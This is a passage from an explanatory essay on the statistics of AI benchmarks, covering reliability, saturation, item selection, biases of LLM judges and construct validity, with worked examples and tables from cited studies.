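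Krajcsi separates two meanings of "reliability" that researchers often confuse. Absolute reliability is the size of the noise, such as a standard error in points. Relative reliability compares the noise with the differences between the people or models tested. G, the ICC and the reliability coefficient are all relative, so they change whenever the pool of people or models changes. A standard error changes much less from one pool to another, so it is worth publishing next to G.

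Winsteps' *Reliability and separation of measures*, a help page for a Rasch program, gives a formula for predicting the reliability in a different sample, if the average noise stays the same:

new reliability = 1 − (1 − old reliability) × (old SD / new SD)²

Suppose the leading models' observed scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 3 points and a reliability of 0.60. If the developer adds enough old and small models to raise that standard deviation to 12 points, the reliability becomes 1 − 0.40/16, or 0.975, and the separation ratio G rises from 1.2 to 6.2, even though the benchmark ranks the leading models no better than before.

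Changing the pool of models can also improve a benchmark's result. Heineman and colleagues computed their signal-to-noise ratio for groups of models trained with four different amounts of computation, with at least eight models in each group.

| Benchmark | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39.8 | 23.9 | 17.8 | 8.2 |
| SocialIQA | 8.7 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
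| MATH 500 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

The column headings give the size of the model that supplied the noise estimate. HellaSwag separates small models far better than large ones, because the larger models' scores lie much closer together. SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, ends up below 2.8, which is roughly the value eight equally good models would produce by chance. MATH 500 is useful only for larger models, because the smallest ones solve so few of its problems that their scores are mostly noise.

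The same applies to LLM judges. The 21 mentioned earlier spread out much more on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

### The reliability paradox

Psychologists met a version of this problem when they began using laboratory tasks to study differences between people. In the Stroop task, participants name the ink colour of a word, and they are slower when the word is the name of a different colour. This effect appeared in every attempt of a large replication project, so it was natural to assume that the size of a person's slowdown would also be a good measure of how well they ignore distractions.

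Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, had students do seven well-known tasks twice, three weeks apart, and computed the ICC between the two sessions. The ICC for the Stroop slowdown was 0.60 in one group of students and 0.66 in another. For the flanker task, in which people report the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows around it, the ICCs were 0.40 and 0.57. People's tendency to notice a large shape before the small shapes that compose it had an ICC of zero, though the average size of the effect was about the same in each session.

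In the flanker task, each participant's response time when all the arrows matched had an ICC of 0.74 in the first group, with a standard error of 24 milliseconds. The slowdown from mismatched arrows had a smaller standard error, 15 milliseconds, but its ICC was 0.40, because subtracting one response time from the other removes most of the difference between fast and slow people. If we ignore changes between sessions, the figures imply that people's true response times had a standard deviation of about 40 milliseconds, while their true slowdowns had one of about 12.

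Researchers test whether an effect exists by dividing its average size by its standard error across people, so variation between people makes the effect harder to establish. The same variation raises the ICC, which treats it as signal. *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* reports a suggestion that some tasks became popular because people differ so little on them.

Something similar could easily happen with AI benchmarks. Suppose a researcher adds an irrelevant sentence to each problem in a mathematics test, and ten models each lose between 18 and 22 points, with a standard error of 2 points. Any laboratory that repeated the experiment would find the effect, but a ranking of the models by points lost would be mostly noise.

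A task can have a large average effect and still show large differences between people, so "paradox" is too strong a word. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports redesigned tasks that measured individual differences reliably in fewer than 100 trials each. Similarly, a well-replicated benchmark finding about models in general is no evidence that the benchmark can rank them.

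### Precision at the top of the scale

Even within one pool, a benchmark measures some models more precisely than others. A single reliability figure averages over them. Stanford gives a formula for conditional reliability, the reliability at a particular level of ability θ:

ρ(θ) = 1 − 1 / (I(θ) × σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the models' abilities, in the log-odds units of the Rasch model, and I(θ) is the information that the test provides about a model of ability θ. Each item adds P(1 − P) to I(θ), where P is the model's chance of solving it. An item is therefore most informative when that chance is 50%, and adds almost nothing when the model is nearly certain to succeed or fail. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1/√I(θ).

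The table shows this calculation for 100 equally difficult items and a σ² of 1. The last two columns compare each model with one that is one unit more able.

| Items solved | Information | Conditional reliability | Score of the better model | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 0.96 | 73% | 4.6 |
| 80% | 16 | 0.94 | 92% | 2.9 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.89 | 96% | 2.0 |
| 95% | 4.75 | 0.79 | 98% | 1.4 |
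| 99% | 0.99 | 0 | 99.6% | 0.6 |

Models are harder to tell apart near the top of the scale, even though error bars are shorter there, because score differences shrink faster than the noise. The standard error of a score falls from 5 points at 50% to 1 point at 99%, while the gap produced by the same difference in ability falls from 23 points in the middle of the scale to 0.6 points at the top.

The formula exaggerates the collapse. In the last row it gives −0.01, which the table shows as zero, while the definition of reliability behind G (true variance divided by true plus error variance) gives 0.50. The two agree closely when the noise is small.

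Leading models are also harder to tell apart because their abilities vary less, a problem known as restriction of range. If their abilities have a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 1, the definition behind G gives a reliability of 0.69 when they solve half the items, 0.45 when they solve 90% and 0.08 when they solve 99%. Adding items of the same difficulty would raise reliability only slowly. Stanford recommends choosing items whose difficulty matches the models being compared.

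### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close together to separate. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced two evaluations in its Intelligence Index with harder sets of tasks, including Terminal-Bench 2.1, that "better separate frontier models". In September, it removed GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test that it still called exceptional, because models had saturated it. The index has since switched to Terminal-Bench 4.0.

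A benchmark can be saturated for one group of models and useful for another. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several leading models score above 90% on MMLU, and that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on MMLU or MATH-500. Indian developers still report both, and their models get their strongest results on them. A missing score doesn't prove saturation, since a company may leave out a benchmark because of its cost or an unflattering result.

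Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to count saturated benchmarks. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best model by its standard error to get a ratio R, and define

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the top five models are tied and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Akhtar and colleagues call a value of at least 0.7 high. By this standard, 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks were saturated.

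That count depends heavily on how they calculate the standard error. They replace the number of items with its square root, because a few very large benchmarks would otherwise have tiny standard errors. A 500-item benchmark counts as having about 22 items. If its top five models' scores range from 92% to 95%, the index is 0.85, which is high. With all 500 items in the formula, the index would be 0.02, which is low. By Wang's rule of thumb, a direct test would find the gap between first and fifth place significant.

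When Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice by using the full number of items, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (correlation 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The usual formula does leave out noise from prompts and from grouped items, so the right standard error is probably between the two. I trust their ranking of benchmarks more than the figure of 29.

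The index also doesn't show whether a test is too easy or too hard. It is just as high when the five best models all score about 30% as when they all score 95%. Akhtar and colleagues call the low-scoring case stagnation, and note that such a benchmark may separate models again once better ones appear.

According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old. With only 60 benchmarks, this difference could easily be due to chance. *EvalSafetyGap* adds that a saturated benchmark can still serve as a coarse filter. This fits the five-model table, where the benchmark can still rule out model E.

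### Items that separate no models

The result also depends on which items the benchmark contains. If k of 12 models solve an item, the item separates each of those k from each of the 12 − k that fail, which is k(12 − k) of the 66 pairs. An item that six models solve separates 36 pairs, the maximum. One that 11 models solve separates 11, and one that all 12 solve separates none.

*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) compares 12 models on IndiaFinBench, a set of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. All 12 models solved 143 of the questions, and none solved another five. These 148 questions, more than a third of the benchmark, did not separate any two of the models.

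| Models that solved the item | Items | Pairs each item separates |
|---|---|---|
| None or all 12 | 148 | 0 |
| 1 or 11 | 72 | 11 |
| 2, 3 or 10 | 52 | 20–27 |
| 4 to 9 | 134 | 27–36 |

The 134 items in the last row are a third of the benchmark but account for 69% of all separations. Pall concludes that a small gap between two models depends on fewer items than the nominal 406.

Deleting the 148 items would make the benchmark appear to separate models better without adding any evidence. The best model solved 59 more items than the worst, a gap of 14.5 percentage points on all 406 items and 22.9 on the remaining 258. The average score would fall from 80% to 71%. The first factor of the Discriminability Score is the spread divided by the average, so it would rise by almost 80%. But McNemar's test would give the same p-value for every pair of models, because it uses only items that exactly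 one of the two solves.

The count k(12 − k) also does not depend on which models succeed. An item that only the six best models solve separates 36 pairs, and so does an item that only the six worst solve. In the second case, the answer key is often wrong or the question ambiguous. To find such items, one has to check whether the models that solve an item also tend to do well on the rest of the test.

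### Measuring how well an item discriminates

The simplest index is the point-biserial correlation, which is the correlation between the results on one item (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and the models' total scores. It is positive if stronger models are more likely to solve the item and negative if weaker ones are. In a worked example of item screening, Stanford flags items with a correlation below 0.2 for revision or replacement.

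This correlation is very noisy when the pool of models is small. With 12 models, its standard error is about 0.3 for an item whose results are unrelated to ability, so roughly a quarter of such items would pass a threshold of 0.2. Exam boards can calculate the correlation from thousands of students, but few benchmark developers have hundreds of models, and many of those models are closely related.

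Item response theory, the family of methods to which the Rasch model belongs, has a parameter for the same property. The two-parameter model gives each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The parameter a controls how steeply the chance of success on an item rises with ability. It is the same for every item in the Rasch model but can vary between items in the two-parameter model. If a is 2, a model whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty has an 88% chance of success, and a model one unit below has a 12% chance. If a is 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, and many more such items are needed to separate the two models. A negative a means that stronger models do worse on the item.

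An item's information in this model is a²P(1 − P). At its own difficulty, an item with an a of 2 provides 16 times as much information as one with an a of 0.5. But for a model three units above that difficulty, the first item provides only about a quarter as much as the second, because the model is almost certain to solve it. How much an item helps to separate a particular set of models therefore depends on the models' abilities relative to its difficulty, as well as on its discrimination parameter.

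### Keeping only the separating items

If a third of the items account for most of the separation between models, a benchmark could keep only those. Qian and colleagues did this with their 15 benchmarks and kept about 35% of the items. They chose items that contributed to the spread of scores and had few inversions, which are cases where a larger model fails an item that a smaller model from the same family solves.

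The rankings from the reduced benchmarks closely matched those from the full ones, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.93. Qian and colleagues conclude that selection gives comparable results with far fewer items. Their own comparison with other ways of choosing items weakens the case for their method:

| Items kept | Correlation with full ranking | Stability | Discriminability Score |
|---|---|---|---|
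| All | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Random selection | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Medium difficulty | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Few inversions and large spread | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.47 |

Random selection preserved the ranking almost as well, with a correlation of 0.91 and a margin of ±0.04. Keeping items of medium difficulty gave the same correlation and the same Discriminability Score as the new method. Only the stability, which is the average correlation between rankings from repeated random samples of the items, was better.

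On the selected items, the strongest model, Qwen3-32B, rose from 69.1% to 92.3% averaged over the benchmarks, while the weakest of the 11 models used for the selection, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, fell from 28.5% to 15.2%. The gap between them grew from 41 points to 77. Qian and colleagues take the larger models' gains as confirmation that the selected items differentiate capable models better. But the method chose items for having a wide spread and for favouring larger models, so the scores were bound to move in this direction.

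Removing items with inversions can create a gap between two equally good models. If a larger and a smaller model each have an independent 50% chance of solving each of 400 items, then on average both solve 100, both fail 100, only the larger model solves 100, and only the smaller one solves 100. Removing the 100 items that only the smaller model solved leaves 300, on which the larger model scores 67% and the smaller one 33%. If both models answered those 300 items again, each would score about 50%.

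The results on real items aren't pure luck, so part of the gap would normally reappear in a second run. That doesn't make the gap trustworthy, because the method assumes that the larger model in a family is better and discards evidence against this. If the smaller model really is better at some kind of problem, removing inversions tends to remove that kind of problem.

This also explains the better stability. When Qian and colleagues set a stricter limit on inversions, stability reached 1.00, meaning the ranking no longer depended on which items they sampled, but its correlation with the ranking on the whole benchmark fell to 0.87.

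### Checking a selection on other models

Only a measurement on models that played no part in the selection can show how much of the wider spread is real. Qian and colleagues ran this check on three versions of Qwen2.5-Base, which are models without instruction training.

| Model | Used to select items | All items | Selected items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 69.1% | 92.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | Yes | 28.5% | 15.2% |
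| Qwen2.5-Base 32B | No | 47.2% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Base 7B | No | 30.6% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Base 1.5B | No | 3.9% | 4.7% |

With the selected items, the gap between the best and worst of the three new models grew from 43 points to 50, or by 15%. Among the models used for the selection, it had grown by 90%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the smallest new model was already near zero and couldn't fall much further. The gap between the other two widened from 17 points to 28, so the selected items probably do separate new models somewhat better.

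Qian and colleagues instead emphasise that ranks changed by one place on average among 14 models. That is an easy test to pass because the three new models' scores are far apart, at 47%, 31% and 4%. The new models also share their architecture with three of the models used for the selection. A better test would use unrelated models of similar ability, which are harder to rank.

Heineman and colleagues selected whole subjects rather than single items. They ranked the subjects of MMLU by signal-to-noise ratio and added them to a subset one at a time, starting with the highest. A subset of 16 subjects had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than all of MMLU. Small models' scores on the subset were also a better guide to which training text would produce the better large model, with decision accuracy 2.6 percentage points higher. For AutoBencher, a set of questions that a language model wrote from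 Wikipedia articles, using a subset of six topics raised decision accuracy by 5 points.

This is stronger evidence than a wider spread, because the outcome differs from the quantity they selected for. A subject with a large spread among small models could still have ranked the large models differently. But they seem to have picked the sizes of 16 and six after seeing the results for every size, so the gains are probably a little overstated. Testing the same subsets on new collections of training text would show by how much.

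They also suggest that a low ratio may be a sign of bad questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of the items contain errors, ten were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. MMLU has 57 subjects, so we would expect about seven by chance, which makes ten weak evidence at best.

Their results show that a benchmark's size is a poor guide to its quality. Most of the benefit of adding items came within the first thousand or so. 1,000 questions from the easier part of ARC gave better decision accuracy than all of MMLU, which is more than ten times as large.

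### What selection leaves out

A benchmark whose items were selected to separate today's models can rank those models well but describe their abilities less accurately. Pall notes that writing questions to cover a subject is a different aim from writing them to separate models. In IndiaFinBench, questions that require arithmetic had the widest range of scores, from 49% to 85%. Questions about interpreting a rule make up 43% of the benchmark, but their scores ranged only from 72% to 93%. Keeping only the items that separate models best would therefore probably turn a test of financial regulation into something closer to a test of arithmetic.

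Some items separate models for reasons mostly unrelated to the subject. Pall's automatic scoring compared each response with a reference answer, and could reject a correct amount because it lacked the currency symbol. On the questions that an LLM judge also reviewed, this scoring marked 99 of one model's answers wrong, and the judge accepted 93 of them. The judge can be wrong too, but if even half of its corrections are right, many items separate models by how they format an answer. Selecting items by spread would keep those items.

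Keeping only the items that separate current models also shortens a benchmark's useful life, because an item that no model can solve today may be among the most useful next year. The five unsolved items in IndiaFinBench could be ones that later models will solve, or their reference answers could be wrong. Someone has to read the items to find out, because the scores would be the same either way.

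### Tests that every model should pass

Some benchmarks are meant to check whether each model meets a fixed standard, not to rank models. Testing specialists call this criterion-referenced testing. A driving test works this way, and it would still serve its purpose if every candidate passed. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that saturation isn't always bad, because on a valid benchmark it can mean that models have solved the task.

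Suppose a company will release a model only if it complies with fewer than 1% of dangerous requests. Ten models are each given 300 such requests and refuse all of them. Their scores don't vary, so the benchmark has no separation, even though this is the result everyone hoped for.

The useful statistic here is how far each model could be from the standard. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would still complete 300 independent requests without a failure about 5% of the time, so a perfect record on 300 requests is just enough to rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests, again with no failures. Judging errors that cancel in a ranking also matter, because a lenient judge could let every model pass.

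A perfect result for all ten models could also mean that the requests are too obvious or that the judge misses harmful answers. The ten scores alone can't rule this out, but the company can run the same test on a model whose safeguards it has removed. If that model also passes, the test is broken. If it fails badly, the test can detect an unsafe model, and the perfect scores of the other ten are evidence that they are safe.

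The 143 IndiaFinBench questions that all 12 models answered correctly don't help rank those models, but deleting them would be a mistake. A bank that wants to know whether a model gets the basic rules right needs those questions, and the next model might get some of them wrong.

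## Why separation is not validity

A benchmark can do well on every statistic described so far without measuring the trait in its name. These statistics show whether the benchmark separates its models and whether its raters agree, but they use only the scores, and raters can produce the same scores by responding to something other than that trait.

### An honesty benchmark that measures length

Suppose the ratings in the five-model table are honesty scores, and the responses of models A to E average 310, 300, 280, 260 and 100 words. Dividing each length by 50 and adding 1.4 gives exactly the five averages in the table: 7.6, 7.4, 7.0, 6.6 and 3.4. The raters may believe they are judging honesty while in fact rewarding length, because longer answers have room for caveats and explanations, which make an answer look candid.

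None of the statistics change. F is still 38.6, the reliability of the averages is still 0.974, and model E still comes last. But E could be the most honest of the five if its short answers are true and the other models' longer answers contain a few invented claims.

Raters may even agree more on a trait the benchmark isn't meant to measure. For example, it is easy to see which of two answers is longer, but checking which is more honest can take an hour.

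### A ceiling without a floor

Reliability does limit validity in one direction. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the attenuation formula, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman. If X is the benchmark score and Y is any other measure of the same models, then

correlation of X and Y = correlation of their true scores × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

If the noise in X is unrelated to the noise in Y, it adds nothing to their covariance but increases both standard deviations. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so noise shrinks it. The square root appears because the standard deviation of the true scores is √reliability times that of the measured scores.

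Two sets of true scores can't correlate at more than 1, so the correlation between the measured scores can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Suppose fact-checkers also audit the five models for honesty, and their audit has a reliability of 0.80. The benchmark's reliability is 0.974, so its correlation with the audit can't exceed √(0.974 × 0.80), or about 0.88. The table shows the correlation with this audit for benchmarks of different quality.

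| Correlation of true scores | Benchmark reliability 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.32 | −0.40 | −0.44 |

Higher reliability raises the ceiling on the correlation in the top row but sets no minimum. A "true score" here is only the average over endless repetitions of the same measurement, so the true score of the honesty benchmark above measures length. If length is unrelated to honesty, the benchmark's correlation with honesty is zero however reliable it is. If longer answers tend to be less honest, a more reliable benchmark ranks models in the wrong order more consistently.

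The ceiling also holds only if the noise in the two measures is unrelated. If the same LLM judge scores both, it can make similar mistakes on each, which can push the correlation above the ceiling. An outside measure of honesty is therefore much more informative if it uses different questions and different raters.

### Where stable errors come from

For a feature such as length to distort a ranking, the raters have to respond to it and the models have to differ in it. *AudioJudge* (2025) describes a case where only the first condition held. All the judges preferred the longer of two spoken responses that people had rated as equal. This preference didn't distort the ranking of models much (the correlation was above 0.9), because it didn't favour particular models and mattered mainly in close comparisons. About 20% of the comparisons were ties.

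Judges also differ in whether they favour longer or shorter responses. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested judges on pairs in which one response was longer but no better. Three judges clearly favoured the longer response, Claude slightly favoured the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. On other pairs, where the shorter response was incomplete, all the judges correctly chose the longer one at least 88% of the time. So a preference for longer answers isn't always a mistake, and the correlation between length and score can't show by itself whether the extra words made the answer better.

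Checking a judge against correct labels may not expose such a shortcut. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that models judging answers about images often preferred the more informative answer even when it was wrong. In the original data, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of comparisons, and the judges were more than 65% accurate. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above guessing. A judge that always picked the more informative answer, without looking at the image, would score 68% on the original data and 50% on the balanced data.

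Averaging several LLM judges doesn't help with preferences that they all share, such as a liking for headings and lists.

A judge may also favour models from its own family, as Qwen favoured its own answers in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. Suppose ten models are equally good, five of them belong to the judge's family, and the judge gives those five an extra half point on a 10-point scale. If each model's average score has a standard error of 0.1, the expected separation ratio is 2.6 and the reliability is 0.87. With four times as many items, they rise to 5.3 and 0.97, although the models are still equally good.

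Scoring rules can have the same effect without any judge. Suppose two models both know the answers to 80% of 1,000 medical questions, but one declines to answer 15% of the questions and the other 2%. If refusals count as wrong answers, and the models refuse easy and hard questions equally often, they score 68% and 78%. That gap is about five standard errors, so it would almost certainly reappear on new questions. It is a fair measure of how much help a user gets, but it would be misleading if the benchmark were presented as a test of medical knowledge.

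Finally, a benchmark can give one part of the trait too much weight. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, found that biology questions dominate the easier part of ARC, which is supposed to test science in general. Suppose biology makes up 70% of such a test. A model that gets 90% in biology and 50% in everything else scores 78%, and beats a model that gets 75% in every subject. Resampling the questions would keep producing the same ranking, because each new sample would be about 70% biology.

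### When the judge's errors depend on the model

A judge that makes mistakes doesn't have to prefer anything to distort a comparison. It is enough for its error rates to differ between models. If a judge marks responses as correct or incorrect, its sensitivity is the share of correct responses that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of incorrect responses that it rejects. The score it gives a model is

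share judged correct = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose models A and B both answer 60% of questions correctly, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers from either. It also accepts 10% of A's wrong answers and 40% of B's, perhaps because B's wrong answers sound more plausible. A then scores 54% + 4% = 58%, and B scores 54% + 16% = 70%. With more questions, the confidence interval for the gap narrows around 12 points, although the true gap is zero.

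*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which such errors reversed the order of two models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, and Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate according to the answer key. Two LLM judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, also marked the answers. The table shows Gemma 3's lead in points, with 95% intervals.

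| | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Corrected with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Corrected with labelled responses from each model | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

The raw verdicts would pass the usual checks, since the gap is significant and the judges agree closely on its size, but both judges have the order wrong. Favouritism towards a related model can't explain this, because Gemma 4 is from the same family as Gemma 3 and still ranked it lower.

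The judges were much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures judge quality by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. Mistral's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's, and the other judge's was 0.53 and 0.18.

Correcting for judge error can make matters worse. A standard formula, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, inverts the equation above to recover a model's accuracy from its score:

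accuracy = (share judged correct + specificity − 1) / J

Estimating the error rates on one model and reusing them for others saves expensive hand labelling. If we apply the same rates to two models, the specificity cancels when we subtract one accuracy from the other, and the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J. With Mistral's J of 0.38, a gap of −12.7 becomes −33. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign, so this correction can't fix a reversed order.

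The PPI++ method, which uses labelled responses from each model, did recover the right order, but it overestimated Gemma 3's lead, and its interval for Mistral excludes the true value. Fiedler concludes that no method fully succeeds when judge quality is this low, and recommends reporting J for every model and the difference in J between the models compared.

Similar values of J don't guarantee a fair comparison either. On the mathematics questions, Gemma 3 was ahead of the other model by only 0.3 points, and the differences in J were small enough to be noise. Gemma 3 was still behind in the raw verdicts, by 4.6 and 3.8 points, with intervals that exclude zero.

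A full reversal may be uncommon, because Fiedler chose the two subjects to contrast a milder case with a severe one, and both models compared are small. Other subjects showed the same pattern to varying degrees.

### Do Arena-Hard's judges follow their rubric?

Arena-Hard separated 87% of its model pairs, so it is a good benchmark for checking whether separation can occur without validity. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) asked Arena-Hard's judges to compare each response with a baseline on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. All six judgments used a five-point scale.

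They then tried to predict the overall verdict from the five criteria, using a weighted sum and a more flexible formula with squares and products of the scores. The unexplained variance is the share of variance in the verdict that the better of the two didn't account for.

| Judge | Unexplained variance in the overall verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
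| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

The criteria were hard to tell apart, with correlations above 0.93 for most pairs. After Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts to Elo-style ratings, which summarise wins and losses in one number per model, the weighted sum explained 99.8% of the variance. They conclude that rankings from such benchmarks can be "in fact largely noise", and that the conversion hides this by making the rankings look stable.

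The regression can't show that the unexplained variance is "noise", because a verdict that the rubric doesn't explain may still be perfectly repeatable. For example, a judge might decide half the questions on correctness alone and the other half on style alone, which could be sensible if half are mathematics problems and half are requests for poems. If the two criteria are unrelated and vary equally, the best weighted sum gives each a weight of one half and leaves 50% of the variance unexplained, even though the judge would give the same verdicts every time. Feuer and colleagues told the judges to consider how much each criterion mattered in the domain, so some of the unexplained variance may come from judges following instructions.

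Some of the unexplained part could also come from the processing, because the software recorded "no preference" when it couldn't extract a judge's answer. This adds errors unrelated to the judge's opinion. Running each judge twice on the same responses would show how much of the unexplained part is noise and how much is a consistent preference outside the rubric's fixed weights, since only the consistent preference would recur.

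A low unexplained share wouldn't make a judge valid either. If a judge scored all five criteria by length and based its verdict on length too, the criteria would explain 100% of the variance in its verdicts.

The near-perfect fit after conversion is also less suspicious than it looks, because averaging over Arena-Hard's 500 prompts legitimately removes noise. If differences between models made up only 10% of the variance in single verdicts, the Spearman-Brown formula would give an average of 500 independent verdicts a reliability of 0.98. And the 99.8% measures how well the criteria predict the final ratings, not how closely a second run would reproduce those ratings.

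Feuer and colleagues also object that Elo-style ratings force models into a single order, even if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This is a fair criticism of ratings in general, but it hardly applies to Arena-Hard, which compares models only with the same baseline, so its data can't contain such a cycle.

Averaging can't remove a preference that recurs on every prompt. The study does raise a real validity problem here, because if the rubric explains only a tenth to three quarters of a judge's verdicts, reading it doesn't reveal what the benchmark rewards. The high correlations between criteria are harder to interpret, because better models may really be more correct, more complete and safer. But completeness and conciseness often conflict, so when nearly all the criteria rise and fall together, it suggests that the judge forms one general impression and reports it five times. A developer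 shouldn't present five such scores as separate findings about a model.

All four judges are old, and the results come from one benchmark and one rubric, so the percentages probably don't apply to current judges.

### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

If benchmarks measure what their names suggest, two tests of reasoning should rank models more similarly than a test of reasoning and a test of bias do. Desai, Truong and colleagues checked this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), using 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, dropped eight that separated models poorly or had formatting problems, and correlated the model rankings on the rest.

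Benchmarks for the same capability mostly agreed, but they often agreed just as well with benchmarks for other capabilities. The results therefore give little reason to treat reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often disagreed, and some correlations in the refusal, safety detection and bias groups were near zero or negative. Noise could explain some of the low values, since it shrinks correlations towards zero, but it can't produce a consistently negative relationship.

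Desai and colleagues then asked whether the scoring method explained the similarities better than the concept did. They predicted the correlation between each pair of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks from whether the pair shared a concept and whether it shared a format.

| How they coded format | Effect of shared format | Effect of shared concept |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, exact match or LLM judge | 0.275 | 0.138 |
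| LLM judge or anything else | 0.526 | −0.058 |

Shared format was the stronger predictor in both versions. With the simpler coding, sharing a concept no longer made two benchmarks more similar. For example, one multiple-choice refusal test ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the LLM-judged refusal tests.

The size of the effect is uncertain because format and concept overlap. Refusal is easiest to test with open questions and an LLM judge, while tests of reasoning often have an answer key. If most of the LLM-judged benchmarks in this analysis are about refusal, the "LLM judge" variable is partly a proxy for refusal, and the regression will attribute similarities caused by the concept to the format. LLM-judged tests also require free responses, so the effect may come from the task as well as the judge. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test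 each concept in every format, as Campbell and Fiske proposed.

The bias benchmarks come closer to such a design, because several have versions for race and for gender. Desai and colleagues found that one benchmark's gender and race versions agreed better with each other than two tests of gender bias did. If the names were accurate, the two tests of gender bias should agree better.

They also identified individual benchmarks that seem to measure something else. BBQ is a well-known bias test, and its accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with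 reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (interval 0.07 to 0.23).

Results on tests of refusal and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) were closer to what the tests' names suggest. Models that did better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse at accepting harmless ones. This is good evidence that the two kinds of test measure different things, but a high refusal score may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse.

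Weak agreement doesn't prove that a safety benchmark is bad. Desai and colleagues point out that a concept like bias may have several parts that don't correlate, and that developers often describe their concepts too vaguely for anyone to tell. Their main results held for models from before and after October 2024, so the results are unlikely to be specific to one generation.

### Checks that do bear on validity

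Checking validity starts with defining the trait and saying what it should be related to. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and, according to *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), found widespread problems, including vague definitions, too few items for the claimed subject and missing reliability checks.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies convergent and discriminant validity to mathematics benchmarks such as MATH and FrontierMath. These benchmarks should agree more closely with one another than with benchmarks of other skills.

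The comparison with other skills is especially important for AI models, because newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything. Suppose two honesty benchmarks correlate at 0.80, and each correlates at 0.85 with a general capability score. Among models of equal capability, the expected correlation between the two honesty benchmarks is only

(0.80 − 0.85²) / (1 − 0.85²) = 0.28

Most of the apparent agreement about honesty is therefore agreement about which models are more capable. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons don't control for general ability.

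*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that researchers should first state a theory of which abilities ought to be related and then compare it with the data. In its example, reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with social intelligence. A mismatch could mean that the benchmark is faulty or that a theory developed for people does not fit language models.

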